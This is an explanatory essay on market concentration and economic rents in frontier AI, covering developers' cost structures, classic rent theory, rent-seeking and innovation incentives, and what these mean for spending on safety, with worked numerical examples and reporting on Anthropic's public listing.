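# Market Concentration and Rents in Frontier AI, and Their Effect on Safety Investment

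## The frontier AI business and the question about its profits

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current capability. In late 2026 the group is small: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, with a few Chinese firms close behind. They earn money by letting people and businesses use their models, and investors value them far above what they earn now. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a market value of about $2 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

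A price like that makes sense only if very large profits arrive later. Economists use the term economic rent for a return above the minimum that keeps a resource in its present use, and they have long argued over which rents serve a useful purpose and which only move money from customers to owners. In frontier AI the argument also matters for safety, because the developers themselves warn that their products could cause catastrophic harm, and preventing harm costs money. Do large, concentrated profits lead companies to spend more or less on prevention?

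### From chips to chatbots

Chatbots rely on a long chain of suppliers. Economists at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divide this chain into five segments in their 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data, foundation models (the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products) and applications.

Training and running large models takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, so AI companies use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of these GPUs. AMD sells rival chips, Broadcom helps large buyers design their own, and Micron makes memory. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the processors that most of these companies design.

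Cloud companies buy the chips, install them in data centres and lease out the computing capacity, known in the industry as compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, and smaller firms such as Nscale and Lambda also lease out Nvidia hardware. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, competes with Anthropic but agreed in 2026 to supply it with compute for up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

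Frontier developers use this compute to train models on text, code and images. Most keep the finished model on machines they control and sell access to it. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, while individuals can subscribe monthly. Other companies build the model into their own software. Some developers, including the Chinese firm Moonshot, instead publish open models, which anyone can download and run.

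Some companies have stakes at more than one stage of the business. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft also sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) notes that Microsoft is both a large shareholder in OpenAI and its largest compute supplier. So when a customer pays for a chatbot, several companies may have a claim on the profit, some of them as both shareholder and supplier.

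### What a developer pays before and after the first sale

To train a model, engineers run vast quantities of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the outputs improve. The developer also pays for earlier experiments, in which researchers test ideas on smaller models and discard many of them, and for further training to refine the new model. It spends all of this before any customer pays for the model. Economists call this cost fixed because it is the same however many people use the model, and sunk because the company cannot get the money back if the model disappoints.

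Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is a running cost that grows with use because every request occupies chips for a time. The OECD economists observe that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than a simple chat, so the cost of using AI may rise even while the price of each token falls.

Contracts make the two kinds of cost hard to separate. A developer must reserve much of its compute years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, and capacity bought at short notice is expensive. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the short-term compute Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year deals. By then the company's commitments and leases had reached about $895.4 billion, nearly all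 for compute and infrastructure, a total also given in The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Some of these contracts are conditional or can be cancelled. Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Much of the cost of inference is therefore fixed in practice, because Anthropic owes it whether or not anyone uses Claude.

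The developer then has little time to earn the money back. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Developers keep releasing newer models because spending on them has brought fairly predictable gains. In a 2024 talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, the economist Anton Korinek explained that the compute used in training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, while better algorithms made each unit go about 2.5 times further. Together, these increased effective compute tenfold a year. A developer that skips a year of this growth can expect to fall behind.

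Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), researchers at the institute Epoch AI, estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI spent more on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5 than it earned, after paying for inference, in the four months that GPT-5 was its leading model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook the base version of GPT-5 within three months. The spending estimate is rough because OpenAI's accounts are private, the researchers had to choose when work on GPT-5 began, and part of that work will also serve later models. The researchers suggest thinking of a frontier model as infrastructure that loses its value very fast.

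### Revenue, margin and two kinds of profit

The example below gives one year of accounts for a hypothetical developer, in millions of dollars, to help distinguish the accounting terms.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 |
| Inference | −600 |
| Gross profit | 400 |
| Sales staff, marketing and offices | −100 |
| Research and training of the next model | −250 |
| Accounting profit | 50 |
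| What the owners' money could have earned elsewhere | −50 |
| Economic profit | 0 |

Revenue is what customers paid during the year. Run rate projects annual revenue from a shorter period. If December sales were 120, the company can multiply by twelve and announce a run rate of 1,440, though it never took in that much. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40 percent. Accounting profit is revenue minus all the costs in the books.

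Economic profit also subtracts what the owners could have earned by investing their money elsewhere, a cost that company accounts leave out. Suppose the owners have 500 in the business and could earn 10 percent a year in an equally risky venture. They give up 50 a year by staying, so the company's accounting profit of 50 only matches what they could earn elsewhere, and its economic profit is zero. If customers had paid 1,100 for the same service, economic profit would have been 100.

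A single year's accounts can mislead, because they subtract the cost of training the next model from the revenue of the current one. If the invented company stopped all research, its accounting profit would jump from 50 to 300, but its customers would then gradually move to newer models. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the industry's losses entirely to this mismatch. At a gross margin of 50 percent, a company can use half its compute to serve customers and earn enough to pay for the other half, which does research. Growth causes the losses. If the company will need three times as much compute next year and wants to spend as much on research now as it will spend on serving customers then, research alone takes one and a half times all the compute it has. On this view, the margin covers all of the company's compute once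 growth slows. That may be right, but a developer whose rivals are still growing has little freedom to slow first.

Published net losses can also mislead, because they include items outside the operating result, which covers only the running of the business. Most of Anthropic's very large net loss in the first half of 2026 came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into its shares. The notes rose in value because the company had become more valuable, and it had to record the increase as a loss.

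### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment means the money, staff and compute a developer devotes to preventing harm from its AI systems, and the delays it accepts for that purpose. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Testers probe a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or weapon design, ideally before release. After release, staff and software monitor for misuse and block it, and some developers open the riskiest functions only to customers they have vetted. Security staff keep intruders away from the model and the company's systems. Anthropic's security worries include spies who apply for jobs under false names, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

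No budget line captures the cost of delay. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed before its listing that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. Suppose the invented developer holds back its next model for three months, and a third of its sales, 40 a month, go to rivals in the meantime. It loses 120 in revenue. If it can cut its inference spending to match, its profit falls by 48, nearly a full year's accounting profit. If it has already contracted for the compute, its profit falls by the whole 120.

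### Two claims about the same money

Defenders of high returns point first to fixed costs. If competition pushed the invented company's prices down to the cost of inference, nothing would be left for research, and no one would train the next model. Safety work is even harder to fund because much of its benefit goes to people who never bought the product, and a developer with thin margins that funds it takes on a cost its rivals avoid. A developer with a comfortable margin has the money both to do this work and to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

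Anthropic is built around a version of this claim. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a public share sale, it describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the public good. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of its directors. Neither arrangement guarantees that money reaches safety work. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) cites the company's admission that it cannot assure investors it will achieve its purpose.

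Critics argue that the same returns entrench the leading companies and feed a race among them. The OECD economists describe how an early lead can reinforce itself. Users supply data that improves the product, AI systems help to build their successors, and firms active at several stages of the chain can favour their own services or withhold their best models from competitors. The economists see these as risks that may grow, but find that model developers currently compete hard.

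According to the argument about racing, the more investors expect the winner to earn, the more they will pay to be first, and the more a developer gives up by being cautious. David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News that people who buy Anthropic's shares are paying for "a race to more autonomous AI", although the company itself admits that its models may improve faster than its ability to make them safe. Anthropic has told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will not slow down alone, though it will let in outside evaluators.

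Korinek's talk suggests how the two halves of the critics' case fit together, even though a secure incumbent has no need to hurry. Firms may compete fiercely early on because the market could later settle on a few of them, so they would be racing for an entrenched position. He favoured slowing AI progress slightly but thought competition made that hard, since rivals abroad would press ahead even if Google and OpenAI agreed to stop. Defenders of large profits can use that point too, because a crowded field is harder to slow than a small one.

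Neither side can yet point to a long record of profits. Anthropic's operating result went from profit to loss in the quarter before it listed, and for now much of the influence of profit comes from the hope of future returns, which persuades investors to put in capital. A developer can spend that capital on safety staff or on more chips, and the two claims differ over which the hope of profit encourages.

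Choosing between them requires answering several narrower questions. How much of a developer's return only repays past spending, and how much could disappear without any loss of useful work? Do frontier developers have real power over prices, or does the money end up with their chip and compute suppliers? Which safety work will customers pay for anyway, and what happens to the rest when a rival is a few months behind? Do richer developers spend more on safety, and is their wealth the reason? Could governments or foundations turn part of the profit into public research? Would the law let competitors agree to slow down without also giving them a way to keep newcomers out?

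## Kinds of economic rent

A frontier developer whose revenue exceeds its running costs may only be recovering what it spent on training, or it may be charging more because its customers have no alternative. Its accounts can look the same in both cases. Between 1817 and 1974, economists developed the terms that distinguish these cases, mostly while studying farmland, factories and import controls.

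### Scarcity rent

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), defined rent as what a farmer pays a landlord for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". He excluded payments for barns, drains and fences, because these are a return on capital invested in the farm.

Ricardo's example has three grades of land, which yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain (an old measure of volume) from the same capital and labour. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. Once the population grows and farmers have to plough the second grade too, owners of the best land can charge 10 quarters, because a farmer does equally well paying 10 for the best land or nothing for the next. When farmers turn to the third grade, rents rise to 20 quarters on the best land and 10 on the second grade. The price of grain has to be high enough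 to keep farmers on the worst land in business. All grain sells at that price, so owners of the better land can collect the value of its extra yield as rent. Ricardo concluded that high rent is a result of expensive grain, not its cause: "a rent is paid because corn is high". If the landlords gave up their rents, bread would cost the same and the farmers on the better land would keep the money.

Owners of chips can earn a scarcity rent in the same way. When demand for compute outruns supply, cloud companies keep old GPUs in service that use more electricity for the same work. The price of compute then has to cover the running cost of those old chips, and the owners of newer chips, which cost less to run, keep the difference. Star researchers earn scarcity rents too. If one researcher can find savings worth $30 million a year, and developers can easily hire others who would find $10 million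 with the same computing budget, rival developers will bid up to $20 million a year extra for the first. The researcher receives this rent, so the developer may be no better off for hiring the better scientist.

Ricardo also explained how such a rent can shrink. If better crop rotation allows the two best grades of land to feed everyone, the third is no longer farmed, the rent on the best land drops from 20 quarters to 10, and the second grade earns no rent. He expected cheaper food to increase the population and demand, so that rents would recover after a considerable time. Similarly, software that does the same AI work on fewer chips would lower the rent on chips, but the rent would rise again if cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

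### Quasi-rent

The supply of land is fixed, but factories can make more chips and developers can train more models. The English economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), extended Ricardo's idea to things that people make but cannot quickly add to. One of his examples is a tax on printing presses. Unless some existing presses are old enough to be ready for scrapping, printers go on printing as much as before at the same price, and the tax comes out of the owners' earnings from the presses. But people still need to expect the same profit before they invest in new presses, so if the tax reduces earnings below that level, fewer people will buy them.

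Marshall called the earnings of the existing presses a quasi-rent. Over a short period they resemble the rent of land, because the presses stay in use whether they earn a lot or a little. Over a period long enough to build new presses, those earnings are needed to get people to build them. In *On Rent* (1893), he wrote that land rent differs from the income on other things in fixed supply "in degree rather than in kind".

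Once a developer has paid to train a model, it gains by selling access at any price above the cost of inference, even if it will never recover the training cost. But it will not train the next model if it expects to lose money again. Marshall used "quasi-rent" for all the income from an old investment, including any that exceeds the investment's cost. When judging a developer's profits, it helps to use the term only for the income that repays the investment and compensates for the risk that it would fail, and to classify any further income by its cause.

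### Innovation rent

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter traced some of the excess to innovation. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he imagined a textile industry that works entirely by hand until one entrepreneur introduces power looms, which let each worker make six times as much cloth. The price of cloth still reflects the cost of hand weaving, so the entrepreneur earns a surplus after paying for the looms and wages. The surplus attracts imitators with their own looms, and the extra cloth pushes the price down until it only covers the new, lower cost. Schumpeter conceded that the profit contains an element of monopoly, because an entrepreneur with a new product has no competitors at first.

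In frontier AI, an innovation rent comes from a capability lead. Suppose one developer's model can repair a kind of software fault that no other model can, and the developer charges $10 for a repair that costs it $3. When a rival's model can do the same job, the price falls towards $3, and customers keep most of the gain. Open models are only months behind the leaders, so such a rent is short-lived.

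### Monopoly rent and political privilege

A monopoly rent arises when something other than a better product keeps rivals out, or when a seller with no close competitor holds back output to raise its price. Suppose the same developer signs a contract that forbids the largest cloud company to offer a rival's model. When the rival learns to repair the fault, the developer loses its capability lead, but the rival still cannot reach the cloud company's customers. The developer can therefore keep its price near $10 and continue to profit.

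Governments can create the same kind of barrier by law, which gives companies a reason to spend money on politics. Gordon Tullock first made this point in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). Anne Krueger reached it independently in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) and named the behaviour rent-seeking. She studied countries that limited imports by licence. Licence holders could buy goods at the world price and sell them at home for much more, so the licences were worth money. From the prices of a sample of Turkish imports in 1968, and allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup for ordinary costs, she calculated that the licences were worth over two and a half times what the goods had cost abroad. For Turkey as a whole, that came to about 15 percent of national product. Her rougher estimate for India in 1964, which covered several controls besides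 import licences, was 7.3 percent of national income.

The AI counterpart would be a licence to train large models, with conditions that only the present leaders can afford to meet. Such a licence could prevent real harm and still earn its holders a rent if it kept competent rivals out. Krueger showed that how officials allocate licences determines how firms compete for them. When Indian officials allocated licences for materials in proportion to factory size, a firm could gain by enlarging a factory that was already partly idle. If a government rationed training permits by the size of a developer's data centres, developers would have a similar reason to build data centres they did not need.

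### One model's returns

An invented example shows how these rents combine. A developer spends $2 billion to train a model, which has a two-in-three chance of succeeding and earning $3 billion above its running costs over its life. Otherwise it earns nothing. The example ignores discounting, so a dollar received later is worth the same as a dollar today, and it assumes that investors care only about the average result.

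Suppose three developers each spend $2 billion on one attempt, and on average two succeed and earn $3 billion each. The group spends $6 billion and earns $6 billion on average, so it breaks even. Each successful developer's extra $1 billion only compensates for the risk of failure. If a government taxed it away, investors would have no reason to fund the next attempt.

Now suppose a contract excludes a rival and raises the surplus of a successful model to $4 billion. The expected surplus is two thirds of that, about $2.67 billion, which exceeds the cost by about $0.67 billion. This excess is monopoly rent, because the developer would have trained the model without the contract.

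| Case | Surplus if the model succeeds | Chance of success | Expected surplus | Expected surplus minus training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | $3 billion | 2 in 3 | $2 billion | 0 |
| Contract excludes a rival | $4 billion | 2 in 3 | $2.67 billion | $0.67 billion |
| Same contract, worse odds | $4 billion | 1 in 2 | $2 billion | 0 |

The last row shows that the excess depends heavily on the chance of success. If the true chance is one in two, the developer only breaks even with the contract and would not have trained the model without it. Outsiders can see the $4 billion surplus but have to estimate the chance of failure, which the developer has a strong incentive to describe as high. The calculation also doesn't show what caused an excess. If the surplus had reached $4 billion because the model was a few months ahead of competing models, the expected excess would still be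 $0.67 billion, but it would be an innovation rent, which competitors could erode.

Discounting would shrink the excess. If the surplus arrived two years after the spending and investors required a 10 percent annual return, the developer would need about $3.63 billion from a successful model, instead of $3 billion, to break even at the original odds. Most of the gap between $3 billion and $4 billion would then be an ordinary return for waiting.

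### What a monopoly costs its customers

Some of what customers lose to a monopoly goes to its owners, and some is lost entirely. Suppose ten customers each want one report written by an AI model. The first would pay up to $10 for it, the second up to $9, and so on down to $1. Each report costs $1 to produce. At a price of $1, all ten buy, and they gain a total of $45 in value beyond what they pay. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price makes the most profit at $6. Five customers buy, the monopolist makes $25, and the buyers gain $10. The remaining $10 is lost because the other five customers no longer buy.

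The missing $10 is the deadweight loss. It falls on customers who would have paid between $1 and $5 but go without because the price is $6. Nearly all of them would have paid more than a report costs. The $25 is a transfer from customers to the owners. On the usual textbook graph of demand and cost, the deadweight loss is a triangle and the transfer is a rectangle.

A price of $1 would leave nothing to pay for training. If training the model had cost $16, a price of $3 would cover it exactly, because eight customers would each pay $2 more than the running cost. That price would still keep some customers out, causing a deadweight loss of $1. A deadweight loss therefore does not prove that a developer's profit is a monopoly rent, since a developer that only recovers its costs can cause one too. In this example, the loss at the monopoly price is ten times as large.

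Economists in the 1950s tried to measure the deadweight-loss triangle for whole economies and found that it was very small. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls that Arnold Harberger put the American loss from monopoly at 0.07 percent of national product, using 1929 data, and that another estimate, for 1954, was 0.01 percent. The result surprised Harberger, since economists had long treated monopoly as a serious problem.

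Harvey Leibenstein tried to explain the result in 1966 by arguing that firms with little competition let their costs rise, so the damage appears as waste inside the firm instead of as profit. Tullock doubted this, because an owner who keeps the profits has good reason to cut waste even when no rival threatens, and looked for the missing money in what the firm had spent to become a monopoly.

### Fighting over the rent

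If a firm that now earns almost nothing could make $100 as a monopolist by spending $99 to drive out its rivals, it would gain by doing so. Proper accounts would then show a profit of only $1, and an economist who judges monopoly by profits would find almost no problem, although the firm has used up $99 of labour and materials to win a privilege that makes its customers worse off. The customers may also spend money to stop it. Tullock compared this with theft, in which the stolen goods only change hands, but the burglar's tools and the householder's locks use up resources that could have made something useful.

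Krueger turned the argument into a model. In an example with invented numbers, farm workers earn $10 a day. An import limit means the country needs only 100 traders, who earn $15 each, or $1,500 altogether. The extra $5 each adds up to a rent of $500. People leave farming to seek licences until the average income in trade falls to $10, which happens when 150 people share the $1,500. The 50 extra people bring in no additional goods, and on the farms they would have produced food worth $500. Society therefore loses an amount equal to the whole rent, on top of the ordinary deadweight loss. Economists call this rent dissipation. In Krueger's full model, the lost output is somewhat less than the value of the rents if each additional farm worker would have produced less than the one before.

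Competition does not always consume the whole rent. Suppose a government will grant one developer an exclusive right worth $667 million, about the size of the monopoly rent in the example above. Two developers lobby for it, and the chance that each one wins equals its share of their combined spending. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect to gain

667 × x / (x + y) − x

in millions of dollars. It does best when one more dollar of lobbying adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, and with two equally matched developers this happens when each spends a quarter of the prize, about $167 million. Together they consume half of the rent. Ten equal contestants would spend $60 million each and consume 90 percent of it. Tullock introduced contests of this kind in 1980, and they leave part of the rent unspent unless the number of contestants is unlimited. In other versions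 the contestants together can spend more than the prize is worth.

How much competition for a rent wastes also depends on the form of the spending. If developers bid for an exclusive contract by offering a cloud company more money, the rent passes to the cloud company and no resources are wasted. Bribes are also transfers, but Krueger observed that if they make government jobs lucrative, people will spend years acquiring qualifications, or wait unemployed, in the hope of getting one. Lobbying directly uses up the working time of lawyers and former officials. A developer that has spent most of a rent on winning it has little left to invest in safety, however protected its market looks.

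It is uncertain how much of a rent people use up in competing for it. Krueger measured the value of the licences and argued that people would surely compete for prizes that large, but she did not estimate how much of the rent they used up, as Henderson notes in an encyclopedia article on rent-seeking. Tullock later thought, tentatively, that democracies do not spend very much on rent-seeking.

Research races can waste money in a similar way. Tullock (2005), in *The Rent-Seeking Society*, describes three companies pursuing a patent worth $1 million. The winner spends $1 million solving ten problems, while the other two each spend $800,000 solving eight of the same problems in secret. Together they spend $2.6 million on work that one company could have done for $1 million. If they foresee this, all three may wait until other people's research has made the job cheaper, which delays the invention.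 Tullock did not call such a race rent-seeking, because it produces an invention. He wanted to reserve the term for spending on government privileges that make society poorer.

### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in the United States captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all the rest through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he repeated the analysis for major industries and the whole nonfarm business economy, and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction.

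Nordhaus's model treats an innovation as a fall in the cost of producing something. If the price falls by as much as the cost, customers get the whole benefit, and if the price doesn't change, the firm gets it. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with changes in prices and profits, and inferred that firms at first kept about 7 percent of each saving. He judged that this share then shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up. At those rates, if an innovation saves $100 a year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. Over twenty years, without discounting, it collects about $35 of the $2,000 saved, or a little under 2 percent.

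The estimate is indirect, because no company reports its profit from innovation separately from its other profits. It credits innovators with all productivity growth, including growth from public research that nobody could have turned into private profit, which makes the share they kept look smaller than it was. Official price statistics often miss improvements in quality, which distorts the measured gain. The rate at which profits fade is partly a matter of judgement. An average over half a century also hides exceptions, such as a drug company with a strong patent, and a frontier developer could be another.

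If AI eventually added $5 trillion a year to economic output, a 2.2 percent share for innovators would still be $110 billion a year, divided among everyone in the supply chain from chip designers to application makers. Anthropic's investors are betting that the total gain will be enormous, or that Anthropic will keep far more of it than innovators usually have.

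## How economists tell productive rents from extractive ones

Economists cannot tell from a developer's accounts where its surplus came from, so they need other evidence to judge it. A rent is productive if valuable work would not happen without it, or if its use creates more value than other people lose. It is extractive if it could disappear without the loss of any useful work, and owners of extractive rents often defend them by blocking entry. Economists use at least five tests to distinguish the two, and the tests often give different answers.

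### Five tests

One test of a rent is whether anyone would do the work without it. In the earlier example, the developer needed a successful model to earn $3 billion, so a tax on any surplus beyond that would not have stopped the project. But that figure depends on the odds of failure, which outsiders can only estimate. The answer also depends on whether someone else would fund the work. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that society would get the right amount of invention only if governments, or other bodies that ignore profit and loss, financed research. If a public laboratory would have done the same work, the rent was unnecessary, even if the developer would have dropped the project without it.

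Economists also check whether a profit comes from adding to supply or from limiting it. A developer adds to supply by training a better model, and limits it by leasing chips and leaving them idle so that rivals cannot train. Inventions are harder to classify. Arrow pointed out that an invention is information, which costs very little to pass on, so society would gain most if everyone could use it free. But then nobody would profit from inventing. Inventors earn money by charging for their work or keeping it to themselves, so every innovation rent involves some restriction. It is therefore fairer to compare what customers have now with what they would have without the invention. Land doesn't fit the test well either, because Ricardo's landlords neither made the land nor held any of it back.

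A rent that rewards innovation should fade as rivals imitate. Economists can track a company's margins over time, using as a rough benchmark Nordhaus's estimate that innovators' share of the gains shrinks by about 20 percent a year. But a margin can also last because the company keeps inventing. Rents can also fade too fast. A developer whose lead lasts three months may never recover its training cost, and investors who notice this will not fund the next model.

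Whether a rent is productive also depends on how the owners use it. The developer in the earlier example, which sells reports to ten customers, only recovers its costs at a price of $3. At the monopoly price of $6 it earns an extra $9, but its customers are $18 worse off, because five of them pay more and three others go without. If the company spends the whole $9 on safety work, that work has to be worth at least $18 to the public to offset the customers' loss. If the owners keep $6 and spend $3 on safety, each safety dollar has to do at least $4 of good, counting the owners' $6 as a gain. Preventing a catastrophe could be worth far more than that, but safety work counts as a benefit of the rent only if the company would not have paid for it anyway.

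The broadest test is whether society as a whole, including the firm's owners, would be better off without the rent. Nelson, Williams and colleagues distinguish static efficiency, the best use of existing technology to make existing products, from dynamic efficiency, which takes account of firms' ability to develop new products and processes. Removing a monopoly rent usually improves static efficiency at once, because the price falls. The effect on dynamic efficiency depends on inventions that nobody has made yet, and even its direction can be unclear. Segal and Whinston, in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries*, consider rules that limit what incumbents may do to newcomers. These rules raise a newcomer's profits at first but lower them later if it succeeds and becomes an incumbent bound by the same rules, so the total reward for entering may rise or fall.

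### Replacing one's own product

To predict how innovation would change without a rent, economists have studied whether firms with market power invent more or less than other firms. Arrow compared a protected monopolist, the only firm able to invent in its market, with an outside inventor who licenses a cheaper method to competing sellers.

Suppose the ten customers still value a report at $10, $9 and so on down to $1, but a report now costs $7 to produce. Competing sellers charge $7, four customers buy, and the sellers make no economic profit. A monopolist charges $9, sells two reports and makes $4. Then an invention cuts the cost to $5. The outside inventor can charge the sellers a royalty of $2 a report and collect $8, because the price stays at $7 and four customers still buy. With the same invention, the monopolist lowers its price to $8, sells three reports and makes $9. But it was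 already making $4, so the invention is worth only $5 to it.

| Fall in cost per report | Outside inventor's gain | Monopolist's profit before | Monopolist's profit after | Monopolist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From $7 to $5 | $8 | $4 | $9 | $5 |
| From $7 to $1 | $25 | $4 | $25 | $21 |

Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces its old one. Arrow proved that the monopolist gains less than the outside inventor from an invention of any size. The gap widens as the invention gets bigger, until it equals the monopolist's old profit, here $4. As a share of the total gain, though, the gap is largest for small improvements.

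Arrow defined a monopolist as a firm protected by barriers to entry. He considered a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can overturn with their own innovations, closer to competition. By that standard, a developer whose rivals catch up every few months is not a monopolist. He also set aside the difficulty of collecting royalties. If competitors can copy an invention freely, a monopolist may have more reason to invent than a competitive firm, since it is the only firm that can use the result.

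Arrow's proof covers cheaper ways of making the same product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse for new products that compete with old ones. In its model, a monopolist that sells both gains more from the new product than a firm that competes against the old one, if the new product is better. The monopolist can set the two prices together, so they don't undercut each other. Arrow's argument therefore fits cheaper inference better than it fits the launch of a more capable model.

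### Inventing to keep rivals out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked in 1982 what an incumbent would do if a newcomer could patent a competing product. Suppose the incumbent makes $100 million while it is alone in its market. If the newcomer gets the patent, each firm makes $40 million, because competition lowers their combined profit. The newcomer will therefore pay up to $40 million for the patent, while the incumbent will pay up to $60 million, the amount it would lose by sharing the market. The incumbent outbids the newcomer, and it may then leave the invention unused because its old product already serves the market.

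In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) points out that a monopolist can outspend rivals that are better at research. Anyone who judged the rent by how the owner spends it would think the research budget productive, though its main purpose would be to keep others out.

The result depends on research being predictable. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) found that when success is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than its challenger, so the challenger wins more often. The incumbent has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even an arbitrarily small lead in a race without uncertainty lets the leader act as a monopolist and still pre-empt its rival. If past research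 doesn't affect a firm's current chance of discovery, no firm can pull ahead, and firms compete vigorously until one succeeds.

Frontier AI resembles both kinds of race. Larger training runs have brought fairly predictable gains, which favours a rich incumbent, but a lead can vanish within months. A newcomer also does not need one particular patent, so an incumbent trying to keep its market would have to outspend every possible rival on each generation of models.

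### Competition and patents

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied the effect of competition on innovation at 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They scored competition in each industry as 1 minus the average profit margin after the cost of capital, so an industry with a margin of 5 percent of sales scored 0.95. Patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, near the middle of the sample, and then fell, so the graph forms an upside-down U.

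Successful inventors may drive out competitors, so a correlation between competition and innovation does not show which causes the other. The team therefore also used policy changes with little obvious link to innovation, including Thatcher-era privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve.

In one economic theory, the effect of competition on invention depends on how close rivals are to each other. Suppose two equally advanced firms each earn $1 million when competition is fierce and $6 million when it is mild, while a firm that pulls ahead earns $10 million in both cases. Pulling ahead adds $9 million under fierce competition but only $4 million under mild competition, so competition encourages equal rivals to invent. A firm that has fallen behind earns almost nothing. Catching up would bring it $1 million under fierce competition and $6 million under mild competition,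 so competition discourages it from inventing. In this theory, tougher competition also leaves more industries with a leader and a laggard, so eventually more competition reduces invention overall.

Later work has made the curve look less general. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relation between competition and patents among American manufacturers. Hashmi suggests that the British results may differ because rivals there were more evenly matched or because the data differ. Liebman and Reynolds (2018), in *Competitive Pressure, Innovation, and Trade Protection*, note that other studies have found both positive and negative relations.

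The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the British data with different methods and put the probability that patenting rises and then falls as competition increases at over 99 percent. But his estimate, like the original, assumes that all industries share one curve. He also remains concerned that patents and profit margins only approximate innovation and competition.

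Profit margins would be a misleading measure of competition in frontier AI. On an index where 1 means perfect competition, a developer with an operating loss would score above 1 even if its customers had no other supplier. Patent counts don't measure work that prevents harm.

### Entrepreneurs, platforms and the state

The American economist William Baumol focused more on what talented people do than on what firms earn. In a 1990 essay, he argued that a society's rules largely determine whether enterprising people add to its output or merely capture a share of it. Wealthy Romans preferred land, moneylending and the proceeds of public office to trade. In imperial China, able people spent years studying for the examinations that led to official posts. His modern examples included lawsuits and company takeovers that only shift wealth. An economist applying his argument to frontier AI would ask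 which activities pay best. If developers earn more by hiring lobbyists than by hiring engineers, his reasoning favors changing the rules over hoping for better founders.

Mariana Mazzucato, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss judge a company by how it treats the people who depend on it. They describe digital platforms that at first rank search results by usefulness, which attracts users and sellers. Once both groups have few alternatives, the platforms give the best positions to paid advertisements, so users get worse results and sellers have to pay to be seen. The three authors call the resulting profit an attention rent.

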